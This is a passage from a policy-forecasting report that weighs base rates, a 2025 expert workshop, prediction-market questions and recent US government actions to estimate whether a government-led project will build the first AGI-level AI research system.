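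The more modest claim, that a government project is the default, fits some of the estimates. They range from 28% in the older study to 59% in the newer tool, with most of the weighted averages in between. A forecaster starting from 59% could reasonably call a project the likely outcome, but not one starting from 28%. Either starting point still needs adjusting for facts about AI that no base rate includes. Suppose the companies' current lead in chips and staff is three times as likely if AGI ends up private as if the government leads. An estimate of 28% would then fall to about 11%, and one of 59% to about 32%. The factor of three is invented, but the example shows that a government project can be less likely than not even when the base rate is high. A forecaster who put most of the weight on past AI should adjust less, because that class already reflects the companies' lead.

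In the newer dataset, consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government project. None of the 35 innovations started in a private laboratory and finished in a government one. If 8% of comparable innovations went through such a takeover, a sample of 35 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The government has taken over whole industries in wartime, such as the railways in 1917, but long after the technology had been developed. There is therefore much more precedent for hiring a leading AI company than for taking one over while it is building AGI. When the government did lead, the military or intelligence agencies were in charge in 77% of cases, on a simple average of the classes.

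The counts offer little evidence about the claim that a project becomes certain once AGI is visibly close, because the datasets record who controlled each technology but not what officials knew beforehand or whether they tried to take control. Two of the disputed inventions suggest that such attempts can fail. In 1898 the Army paid Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to develop a flying machine. It crashed twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. In 1959 the Pentagon gave a company almost $1 million to build a laser based on the physicist Gordon Gould's ideas, and classified the work so strictly that Gould could not get clearance to take part. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser the next year at the private Hughes laboratory.

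## What a panel of forecasters and policy experts predicted

A base rate doesn't account for what is different about AI, so forecasters have to decide how far to adjust it. In early 2025, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to do this in a three-hour online workshop. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10 system, assuming the first such system appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The organisers wanted a better basis for planning than the confident claims being made at the time, which they feared could become self-fulfilling.

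### What the participants had to forecast

The tenfold speed-up that defines AIR-10 covers only research on better algorithms and new designs for AI systems, not hardware or the engineering of large training runs. In principle, an experiment could settle whether a system qualifies. Some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022, and others would work for one week with the new system. Judges who did not know which teams had the system would then compare the results. If nobody runs this experiment, as is probable, a panel of AI experts would decide from the available evidence.

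Aschenbrenner defines AGI similarly, as AI that can compress ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. The workshop is therefore relevant to his forecast, but he predicted only that some government project would exist, while the participants had to judge whether one would be the first to reach AIR-10.

The question is conditional on AIR-10 first appearing in the United States by 31 December 2035. An American company that trained its model in a foreign datacentre would still count. Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose 2035 because nearer scenarios matter more to today's policymakers, and because the world may have changed too much by a later date to forecast sensibly.

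Participants also divided their probability among five forms of project. A government takeover of a company counts as nationalisation only if it happens during the final push to AIR-10. After an earlier takeover, the project would count as a government laboratory.

### How the workshop ran

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see one another's answers and revise their own. The original Delphi method aims for a consensus, while IDEA lets participants continue to disagree. Anderson-Samways and Delaney preferred IDEA because they thought that a consensus on this question was unlikely and would give a false sense of certainty.

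In the *investigate* stage, the participants studied the definitions, and Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster, trained them to express uncertainty in numbers. Each participant then used an app to enter a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their reasons, without seeing anyone else's answers. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used the same protocol, asking for a range helps reduce overconfidence.

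The *discuss* stage began when the app revealed all the forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms. The organisers then presented the historical reference classes and their interactive tool, and a facilitator from RAND led a conversation about where participants disagreed. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. In the *estimate* stage, participants gave their final forecasts, and in the *aggregate* stage the organisers averaged them.

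Some evidence suggests that this procedure works. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and sea temperature. The 76 participants were randomly assigned to eight groups. The groups' averages were more accurate than the median individual both before and after discussion. After discussion, six of the eight groups beat three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate, though usually only slightly.

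This is a good reason to trust an average over a single expert, but a much weaker reason to trust the workshop's 34%. The reef questions were about measurements that monitoring programmes would soon collect, while the 34% is for a political event that could be a decade away and has no close precedent.

### The forecasts

The forecasters gave an average of 28% and the policy experts gave 40%. Participants' 90% intervals around their own forecasts ran from 11% to 61% on average. Even the top of that range is far below what "inevitable" implies. The central figure is also too low for a government project to be the default outcome, at least for AIR-10.

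The table shows the average forecast for each form of project, with the number of participants who gave each reason in brackets.

| Form | Forecast | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Avoids picking one winner (4); the category is broad (2); common in the past (2); may need no public money (1) | Companies are rivals (2); the administration may not want to coordinate it (2); hard to set up quickly (1) |
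| Single contractor | 9% | Companies may welcome a contract (2); officials may prefer private development (1) | Means picking one winner (2); Congress is slow to fund it (1); companies have weaker security (1) |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Officials could ban private AGI research and hire the staff (1); includes early takeovers (1) | Far behind companies in talent and compute (4); little precedent in information technology (1); tight budgets (1) |
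| Nationalisation | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it (1) | Politically unpopular (3); more likely after training has finished (2); could stifle innovation (1); staff might resign (1); no historical cases (1) |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A quick response if a military adversary gets very advanced AI (5); recent use of the Defense Production Act (1) | Politically unpopular (3); companies want to build AIR-10 anyway (2); staff might leave (1) |

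The consortium and the single contractor account for 23 of the 34 percentage points, while nationalisation and legal compulsion account for only 7. The panel expected that if the government led a project, it would work mostly with more or less willing companies, which is closer to the joint venture Aschenbrenner describes than to a seizure.

The 34% also includes quiet contracts and consortia that need no federal spending, so the chance of a project on the scale of the original Manhattan Project must be lower, probably much lower.

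### The participants' reasons

On the main question, four participants argued that the government would rather support private companies than replace them, because it favors free markets or lacks its own experts. Four participants also argued that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had carried out any plan. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it and its strategic importance had become clear. One doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the leading companies.

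Fewer people offered reasons to expect a project. Three cited national security, especially if China seemed to be catching up with or overtaking the United States. One participant noted that a congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project. One pointed to the government's long involvement in risky new technology, although one also observed that it had led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

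Some of the objections concern only the wording of the question. A forecaster who expected officials to take a copy of AIR-10 a month after a company built it would have to answer "no", even if that copy gave the government nearly everything it wanted. The low forecast therefore does not mean that the participants expected companies to keep control afterwards. The argument that the government prefers a supporting role is a stronger objection to predictions like Aschenbrenner's, because it applies to any definition of a project.

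The number of participants who gave a reason also does not show how likely they thought the outcome was. Five participants said that legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, more than gave any other reason in the workshop. Yet compulsion received the lowest forecast of the five forms. The participants evidently thought that this emergency was improbable, or that the government would respond in another way.

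The reasons for expecting a contract combine cooperation and coercion. A company already trying to build AIR-10 would get money and perhaps some legal protection from a government contract, but it might also sign for fear of harsher treatment if it refused. A company worried about safety might sign to get a say in how fast the project went. As a reason to expect a consortium, one participant cited OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. Rivalry could easily keep companies from honoring that promise, and two participants raised the same problem about consortia in general.

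Assuming that a government project builds AIR-10, participants gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would have primary control. The policy experts gave 53% and the forecasters 40%. As reasons to expect this, four participants argued that national security would be the main reason to have a project, and three mentioned the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support. Individual participants countered that military control could shut out foreign researchers, on whom the leading laboratories depend, and that the Department of Energy has more supercomputers.

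Multiplying 34% by 46% gives roughly a 16% chance that AIR-10 comes from a project under military or intelligence control, again assuming it appears in the United States by 2035. The historical share of military control was much higher, at 77%, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney calculated it only after the workshop. Some participants might have raised their forecasts if they had seen it.

### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

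Workshop participants were not asked how likely AIR-10 was to appear in the United States by the end of 2035. To estimate the chance that a government-led project builds it by then, readers would need to multiply the workshop's forecast by their own estimate of that likelihood.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the deadline. The chance that a government-led project builds it there is then 0.60 × 34%, or about 20%. The chance that a private project does is about 40%, and the remaining 40% is the chance that AIR-10 does not first appear in the United States by then.

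A reader of the November 2026 forecasts might be much more confident about the technology, since Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher, a similar milestone, in 2027. If that reader puts the chance of AIR-10 by 2035 at 95%, the same calculation gives 32% for a government-led project and 63% for a private one.

That 32% is probably too high, because evidence that AIR-10 is coming also suggests that it will come sooner, and four participants thought an early arrival would favour the companies. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose the participants thought that AIR-10, if built at all, had a 40% chance of coming before 2029, and that a government-led project had a 16% chance of building it in that case but a 46% chance if it came later. The project's chance of building AIR-10, if it is built at all, would then be 0.40 × 16% + 0.60 × 46%, which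 is 34%. If the chance of an early arrival rose to 80%, that conditional forecast would fall to 22%, and multiplying it by a 95% chance that AIR-10 is built would give 21%. This is almost the same as the 20% forecast (60% × 34%) of someone who gives AIR-10 only a 60% chance of being built.

These results exclude government AGI projects that fail, come second, or begin only after a private company has reached AIR-10, so none of them is the probability that the US government ever runs such a project.

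### How little the discussion settled

Differences in the participants' initial forecasts on the main question accounted for 90% of the variation in their final forecasts (R² = 0.9). Participants who began with higher forecasts than others mostly ended with higher ones too.

Every participant revised some forecasts, usually by a little, and most raised their answer to the main question after seeing the historical cases. Those who said which class of cases had influenced them named megaprojects most often. A high R² is compatible with such revisions, since it would have been exactly 1 if everyone had added ten percentage points to each forecast. The final forecasts resembled the initial ones slightly more than they did those from the middle of the workshop, so the conversation may have undone some of the effect of the historical data, though with eleven people the difference could also be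 chance.

The participants did not become more certain either. The average width of their 90% intervals went from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1. The two people with the lowest final forecasts remained sceptical about a government project but became much less certain, with one widening their interval from 2–16% to 0–35% and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked participants to imagine an ideal forecaster, perfectly rational and with all the information anyone could gather. Each participant's interval is the range they were 90% sure would contain this forecaster's probability. The intervals were defined this way because the outcome will be a yes or no, which can't show whether a range such as 11% to 61% was right. For practice, the policy experts guessed where forecasts on the website Metaculus stood, on questions such as whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon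 before 2026.

A wide interval means that a participant thought better information or reasoning could change their forecast a lot. The 11% and 61% are the averages of the participants' lower and upper bounds, so they do not show how far apart the eleven central forecasts were. Some specialists in the protocol would use such intervals only to make participants think harder, and would then discard the intervals. Anderson-Samways and Delaney tried three other ways of combining the answers, including one that ignored the intervals, and got broadly similar results.

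### How much weight the panel can bear

Eleven people are enough for the method, since expanding a group beyond about a dozen does little for its accuracy, but each person's answer still has a large effect on the results. If one participant had answered 50 points higher, the average would have risen by 4.5 points. The 12-point gap between experts and forecasters is even more sensitive to individual answers. If one expert's forecast had been 30 points lower, the gap would have been half as large.

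How the organisers chose participants could also have affected the result. They listed 82 people from relevant publications, think tanks, former officials and their own professional networks, and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. The policy experts had between them worked in the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory, an intelligence research agency and the government-facing divisions of two large AI companies. They know how Washington buys technology, but because they have spent their careers on government programmes, they may find another one easier to imagine, which could help explain their higher forecast.

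The reef study is another reason to be careful about recommendations and credentials. Hemming and colleagues found no important correlation between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise, and the best performers were not people their peers had recommended.

The professional forecasters have track records, but there is little evidence for trusting them more than the experts on this kind of question, and so no strong reason to prefer their 28% to the experts' 40%. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall,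 and people who did well on these short-term questions held no distinctive view of the long-term risks.

Both groups in that tournament badly underestimated AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. If the workshop's participants made the same mistake, they assumed the government would have more time than it will, and the 34% estimate is too high. Faster progress could frighten officials into acting sooner, but they would have to act very quickly to take charge before AIR-10.

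### The long-range record of expert forecasts

Few researchers have checked forecasts made ten or more years ahead. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), concluded that we can learn little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with. The review found many of these faults in one of the two Delphi studies that Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite as encouraging.

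Other checks of Delphi forecasts have reached different conclusions. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) re-examined a 1987 forecast in which 50 professionals judged 31 possible developments in brain injury treatment. The panel correctly predicted whether a development would happen in roughly 80% of cases, but it too often predicted developments that did not happen. Parente had run the original exercise, so this was not an independent test. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) re-examined a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that it was too optimistic and that many of the original contributors had lost faith in the project.

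The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these predictions in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* by squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Specialists scored 0.034 when predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and other participants scored 0.057. Specialists did no better than other participants at predicting changes to national borders (0.097 against 0.092), and errors about borders grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear powers.

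The nuclear result gives slight support to the workshop's forecasts, because it also concerns whether a state will carry through a strategic weapons project. But the specialists in 1988 and 1997 could already see Pakistan and North Korea working on a bomb, while in early 2025 there was no US government AGI project to observe. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, but AI changes quickly. Their samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Anderson-Samways and Delaney accept that the true uncertainty could be even wider than 11–61%.

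### What has changed since early 2025

Several of the participants' arguments have become stronger or weaker since the workshop. The argument that AIR-10 might come too soon for the government to act is much stronger now that some forecasters expect a similar system in 2027. Companies have also raised their spending so much that a federal project the size of the original Manhattan Project would add only a fraction to it.

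The arguments against coercion now look weaker. Three participants thought the political climate ruled out legal compulsion and was unlikely to change. About a year later, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and by mid-2026 officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in the leading laboratories. These events should raise the forecast for compulsion somewhat above 3%, but the threat concerned the terms of use for a finished model, which is much less drastic than ordering a company to train one.

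The 34% figure is probably too high for a government-led project that reaches AIR-10 first, because the loss of time affects every form of project, while the change in politics mainly affects the coercive ones. But a project at a later stage has not necessarily become less likely. Several participants thought the government might care more about systems closer to superintelligence than about AIR-10. One wrote of the AIR-10 threshold, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention". Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that future research could ask who will build the first superintelligence, or whether the government will acquire an AIR-10 system that it did not develop. A panel that answered those questions could give a higher figure without contradicting this forecast.

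## What forecasting platforms and prediction markets say

The workshop participants gave their forecasts once, in early 2025, whereas public forecasting sites take predictions from anyone and keep updating them. These sites' probabilities for some kind of government project or takeover range from 9% to 78%. Much of the difference arises because the questions count very different events as a "yes". Some of it comes from markets with too few traders for the price to be informative.

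Metaculus collects forecasts without betting and scores its users on accuracy. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts for real money. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 40 cents, the price implies a probability of about 40%. Manifold works similarly but with play money, and its users write many of the questions and decide how they resolve.

### What each question would count

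Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, a title that includes no country or budget. *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (Metaculus, 2021) concerns whether that group will be part of a government project, but its title doesn't identify which government. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (Metaculus, 2025) covers only the United States and has a deadline at the start of 2029.

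Kalshi has a similar question with a deadline one year later. According to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* (2026), it resolves as yes if the government has taken "operational control" of any private AI company or project. Octagon AI, which also tracks Kalshi's prices, gives the same rule. The company doesn't have to be a leading one, so if the government bought a biotech start-up before 2030, as it does later in Cheng and Katzke's scenario, the question could resolve as yes without the government getting any closer to AGI.

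The rules vary most on Manifold. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* resolves yes if the government takes over the company or its main models, or if there are credible reports that it consistently pressures OpenAI's chief executive into decisions that serve the government's aims. A voluntary contract does not count. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* has the same rules. One trader asked whether forcing Anthropic into a federal project to train superintelligence would count, and the question's creator leaned towards yes.

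These rules are almost the reverse of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test. Steady pressure on a chief executive could resolve a question as yes, even if officials never controlled a training run or received a model. The question would resolve as no if a company voluntarily signed a contract that let officials do both. The probability on these questions could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of a government-led project.

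Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* is stricter. It requires officials to manage the company directly or be able to overrule its leaders, and it excludes ordinary regulation. People could still disagree about borderline cases. In June 2026 a government order to block foreign users led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline worldwide. Prediction Hunt's *Anthropic Equity Stake Odds Drop to 23%* describes this as "de facto operational control", which is almost the wording of Kalshi's rule. Others could reasonably call it regulation, since the order only concerned who could use two products.

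The term "nationalised" is no clearer. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves partly on whether leading news networks or the government use that word, so a large share purchase might count if enough headlines called it nationalisation. On another question, Manifold users in February 2025 gave a 31% chance that OpenAI would be nationalised or "have the Defense Production Act applied to it" by mid-2030. On a literal reading, a routine priority order for a product OpenAI already sells would be enough. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* does define "soft" and "hard" nationalisation separately. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* accepts federal ownership or control of one major laboratory. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* republishes a similar Manifold question with a later deadline.

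Two Manifold questions use the name "Manhattan Project" with spending thresholds that differ by a factor of 100. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* takes its conditions from Aschenbrenner: at least 200 researchers at a secure site, a mainly national security purpose, and $1 trillion spent on compute before the deadline. *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* requires only that either government invest $10 billion in a single AI project. The project need not aim for AGI, and Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is 22 times the $10 billion threshold.

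Finally, Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* lets traders choose between companies, universities and governments.

| Question | Deadline | What counts as yes | Date of reading | Participants | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI | None before 2050 | Launch of such a project | October 2025; July–October 2026 | 89; 91 | Median date 22 November 2027; 19 February 2028 |
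| Metaculus: first AGI comes from a government project | Forecasting closes in 2039; resolution scheduled for 2099 | The developers belong to a government project | July–October 2026 | 97 | 11% |
| Metaculus: US government control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | The government takes control | Autumn 2025; June 2026 | 82; 111 | 20%; 23% |
| Kalshi, from PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI: control of any AI company or project | Before 2030 | "Operational control" | March 2026; April 2026 | Unknown (419 contracts traded) | 37%; 40% |
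| Manifold: control of OpenAI | Before 2030 | Managerial authority; steady pressure on the chief executive counts | Early 2026 | 88 | 21% |
| Manifold: control of Anthropic | Before 2030 | Same as for OpenAI | April 2026 | 23 | 23% |
| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | Direct management or power to overrule leaders | April 2026 | 4 | 14% |
| Manifold: major AI laboratory nationalised | Before 2029 | Federal ownership or control | September 2025 | 9 | 23% |
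| Manifold, from CoinRithm: top US laboratory nationalised | End of 2030 | Nationalisation | June 2026 | 39 | 65% |
| Manifold: any frontier company nationalised | Before 2030 | Separate "soft" and "hard" definitions | September 2025 | 9 | Soft 78%; hard 47% |
| Manifold: "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Before 2029 | 200 researchers at a secure site, security purpose, $1 trillion of compute | January 2025 | 42 | 35% |
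| Manifold: US or Chinese AI "Manhattan Project" | By 2030 | One project of $10 billion or more, or a large laboratory nationalised | April 2026 | 7 | 77% |
| Manifold: government first to reveal human-level AGI | End of 2029 | A government or coalition reveals it first | November 2025 | 60 | 9% |

No forecast is close to 100%, even under the loosest rules. The two highest figures, 77% and 78%, come from only seven and nine people respectively. The three yes-or-no questions with more than 80 participants most recently stood at 11%, 21% and 23%.

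### An early launch and an unlikely win

Metaculus users see even odds that a Manhattan or Apollo project will begin by around early 2028, but only an 11% chance that a government project will build the first AGI. Both forecasts could be right. In the latest reading, users put a quarter of the probability on start dates after July 2033. In December 2024, they put 18.5% on dates after 2049, which would include the possibility that a project never starts.

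The median is probably also too early. In the latest reading, another quarter of the probability was on dates before 10 July 2026, which had passed or was days away at the time. Some users had presumably not updated their forecasts recently, unless they suspected a secret project already existed. If no project had begun by then, removing that quarter and rescaling the rest would move the median to around 2030, assuming the probability between early 2028 and mid-2033 is spread fairly evenly.

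Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system is November 2030. If a government project has a 50% chance of starting before AGI arrives, an 11% chance that a government builds AGI first implies that such a project, once started, would have about a 22% chance of getting there first. If the chance of starting before AGI arrives is 70%, that figure falls to 16%. Either figure is plausible for a programme that starts years behind the companies and has to recruit from them.

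It is also unclear how to classify a company that trains AGI under a government contract. On a separate question, Metaculus users gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation. Together with the 11%, that leaves 2% for everyone else if the two categories do not overlap, but such a company might belong in both. The workshop explicitly counted these contracts as government-led, which helps to explain its higher figure of 34%. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the forecasts for a government laboratory, a nationalised company and legal compulsion also add up to 11%, though this may be a coincidence.

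The 9% on Manifold is close to the 11% on Metaculus, but Manifold traders are predicting who will be first to reveal human-level AGI by the end of 2029, and a government that built it in secret might not reveal it. Both figures also include non-US governments, so the chance of a US project being first should be somewhat lower.

The Metaculus figure has hardly moved. It was 10% in October 2024, 11.2% a year later and 11% most recently, while the number of forecasters rose from 90 to 97. This might reflect a settled judgement, or it might mean that few people return to a question that closes at the end of 2039 and may not resolve until 2099. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that the first AGI would come from a nationalised organisation. A nationalised organisation would presumably count as a government project, so this probability should not be higher than the one for the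 broader question. It was higher by only about two percentage points, and the two questions had different participants.

### How much the deadlines explain

Kalshi's price is higher than the Metaculus forecast for government control partly because it covers an extra year. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 23% chance of control before 2029, which leaves a 77% chance of none for about two and a half years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 10% a year, because 0.90 to the power of 2.5 is about 0.77. Adding 2029 lowers the chance of no takeover to 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.69. That makes the chance of government control before 2030 just over 30%, compared with 37–40% on Kalshi.

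The extra year therefore explains about half of the gap. For it to explain all of the gap, the risk in 2029 alone would have to be between 18% and 22%, about twice the average for the earlier years. This is possible, because a new presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. The Metaculus question covers almost exactly the rest of Trump's term, while the Kalshi market adds most of his successor's first year. AI will also be more capable by then, and officials may be more frightened of it. But the two forecasts were taken a couple of months apart, and the rules may differ in ways that matter more than the extra year.

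Deadlines explain even less of the gap between the Metaculus forecast and the 65% chance that a top US laboratory will be nationalised by the end of 2030. Extending the Metaculus forecast to that date at the same yearly rate gives 37%. Nationalisation should also be less likely than control, since a government can control a company without owning it. Some of the 39 forecasters may be using a looser definition of nationalisation. The nationalisation forecast was 42% in February 2025 and rose 23 points in 16 months.

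A forecast can also fall simply because less time remains before a deadline. Manifold traders raised their estimate of the chance of government control of OpenAI by 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The estimate was 37% in November, 30% in April 2025 and 21% in early 2026. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, the passage of time would have lowered the estimate to about 30% by early 2026, which accounts for less than half of the fall. The rest suggests that traders became more sceptical about a takeover, or that the excitement about the essays wore off.

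Forecasts on similar questions can also diverge for events only months away. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared two forecasts of whether the American midterm elections would be free and fair. Manifold traders gave a 41% chance that they would not be, while the Metaculus forecast implied 8%. The Metaculus rules allowed for isolated problems, while the Manifold question relied on the opinions of observers and the media, who often find something to criticise. The blog's author was unsure whether these differences in the rules explained the whole gap.

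### Thin trading and money locked up for years

Octagon AI reports that traders had exchanged only 419 contracts in Kalshi's market on government control. Each contract pays at most $1, so no more than $419 was at stake. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten reports that several thousand people put $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by February. One modest order can move the price in a market as small as Kalshi's. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43% two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either change.

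Someone who thinks the price is wrong may still have little reason to correct it. In the spring, a contract that paid out if the government took control cost 40 cents, and the opposite contract cost 62 cents. Buyers of the opposite contract would have had to wait until the end of 2029, about 3.7 years, to collect. If the exchange paid no interest on their stake and a safe investment earned 4% a year, 62 cents invested safely would have grown to about 72 cents by then. Betting against government control therefore made sense only for someone who thought there was more than a 72% chance that it wouldn't happen. Over the same period, 40 cents would have grown to about 46 cents.

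Anyone who put the probability of government control between 28% and 46% would therefore have had no financial reason to trade at those prices. The Metaculus forecast, extended to 2030, is just over 30%, within that range, so Kalshi's 40% is not good evidence that its traders disagree with Metaculus users. Fees would widen the range, and interest on the stake would narrow it.

Few people have a reason to put more money into the market. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, worries that prediction markets are drifting towards short-term bets on sport and cryptocurrency prices. Well-informed traders can only profit if someone else is willing to lose. Buterin lists three kinds of people who might be: traders with foolish opinions, people who subsidise a market to learn from its price, and people who use it as insurance. A bet that pays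 in 2030 has little appeal for gamblers. Anyone who subsidised the market would be paying for a forecast that everyone else could read for free. Anthropic's shareholders might want insurance against a takeover, but a market with a few hundred dollars in it cannot provide much.

Play money avoids some of these problems, because traders don't give up a real investment while they wait. But they also lose no real money when they are wrong, and a single enthusiast can have a large influence. In the Anthropic market, one trader placed an order for 3,000 units of play money to bet against a takeover whenever the price reached 25%. The market's total trading volume was about 2,300 units, so this order could hold the price below 25% against any ordinary buyer. The stricter question about Anthropic had four traders and gave a 14% chance by the end of 2027, which is equivalent to 28% before 2030 if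 the yearly rate stays constant. That is higher than the 23% on the looser question, even though anything that satisfies the strict rules should probably satisfy the loose ones too.

The market based on Aschenbrenner's conditions was probably overpriced at 35%, because a "yes" required the government both to spend $1 trillion on compute in about four years and to gather the researchers at a secure site. One trader called the spending condition "a very high bar". Another noted that such projects tend to be secret, so people would dispute a "no" resolution. Every question about a covert project has this problem.

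Markets on shorter-term questions attract more attention but can swing widely on political news. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the odds of a federal stake in OpenAI rose from 18% to 64% in three days in June 2026, amid talk of equity stakes. Later that month, the odds of a stake in Anthropic before 2027 fell from 36% to 23% in three days, with Kalshi at 26% and Polymarket at 20%. These prices are weak evidence about whether there will be a government-led project, because a stake would not necessarily give officials any control over training.

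### What AI forecasters can add

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI bots, and such systems could help with questions that people neglect. An AI could update its forecast of a government project every day, while many of the 91 people who gave Metaculus a launch date may not have looked at the question for years. It could also forecast the project under several deadlines and definitions at once, and check that it never gives nationalisation a higher probability than the wider category of government control.

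Doing well in a tournament would not show that an AI can predict a political event several years away. Organisers can only score questions that have already resolved, so the scores do not directly test forecasts for 2029 or 2030, and there are no past AGI projects on which to score anyone. Agreement among several bots would not be strong evidence either, because they may have learned from the same essays and news reports. An AI can also copy the market price. Octagon AI publishes its model's forecast beside Kalshi's price for government control, and both stood at exactly 40%.

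AI forecasters would be more useful on the smaller decisions that might lead to a project, such as whether Congress renews the Defense Production Act after 11 December 2026, or whether the Commerce Department reserves a large computing cluster for defence work within a year. Those questions resolve soon enough to check the forecasts, and a forecaster who did well on many of them would deserve more trust on what comes next.

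## What the US government has done since 2024

The US government has made several smaller decisions that could lead to a government AGI project, and officials have often invoked the Manhattan Project while making them. But as of early December 2026, no publicly known programme let the government both control the training of a frontier model and possess the finished model. Most government action since November 2024 has concerned buying, testing or restricting the systems that companies build.

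### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its annual *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

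The proposal had two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and would fund those contracts. Congress would also tell the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders, so that suppliers would serve the project first. Neither step involves merging the companies or taking them over.

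The word "acquiring" suggests that the government would end up with the finished system, which is half of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project. But the commissioners did not specify who would decide when training starts and stops, so Congress could have adopted the whole recommendation and created only a very large purchasing programme.

The goal was also unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A model that only equalled people would meet the first description but not the second, so officials and companies could have disagreed about whether the project had succeeded.

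The commission took testimony from 59 witnesses that year but offered very little evidence of a race to AGI. Its report of almost 800 pages mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. The commissioners noted that China wants to lead the world in AI. China's 2017 plan for doing so aimed for an AI industry worth about $190 billion by 2030, which is an ambitious industrial goal but far short of a plan to build superintelligence. We can't tell from a 2017 plan what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024, but the burden of proof was on the people proposing a race.

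The recommendation is still some evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction. Five months after he published *Situational Awareness*, a dozen commissioners from both parties unanimously endorsed something like the project he predicted. But the commission can only advise, and Congress would have to fund the project.

### What Congress did with it

Congress did not create the programme. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still promoting it when Axios (2025) interviewed them in February 2025. In its next annual report, the commission asked for another big initiative, on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

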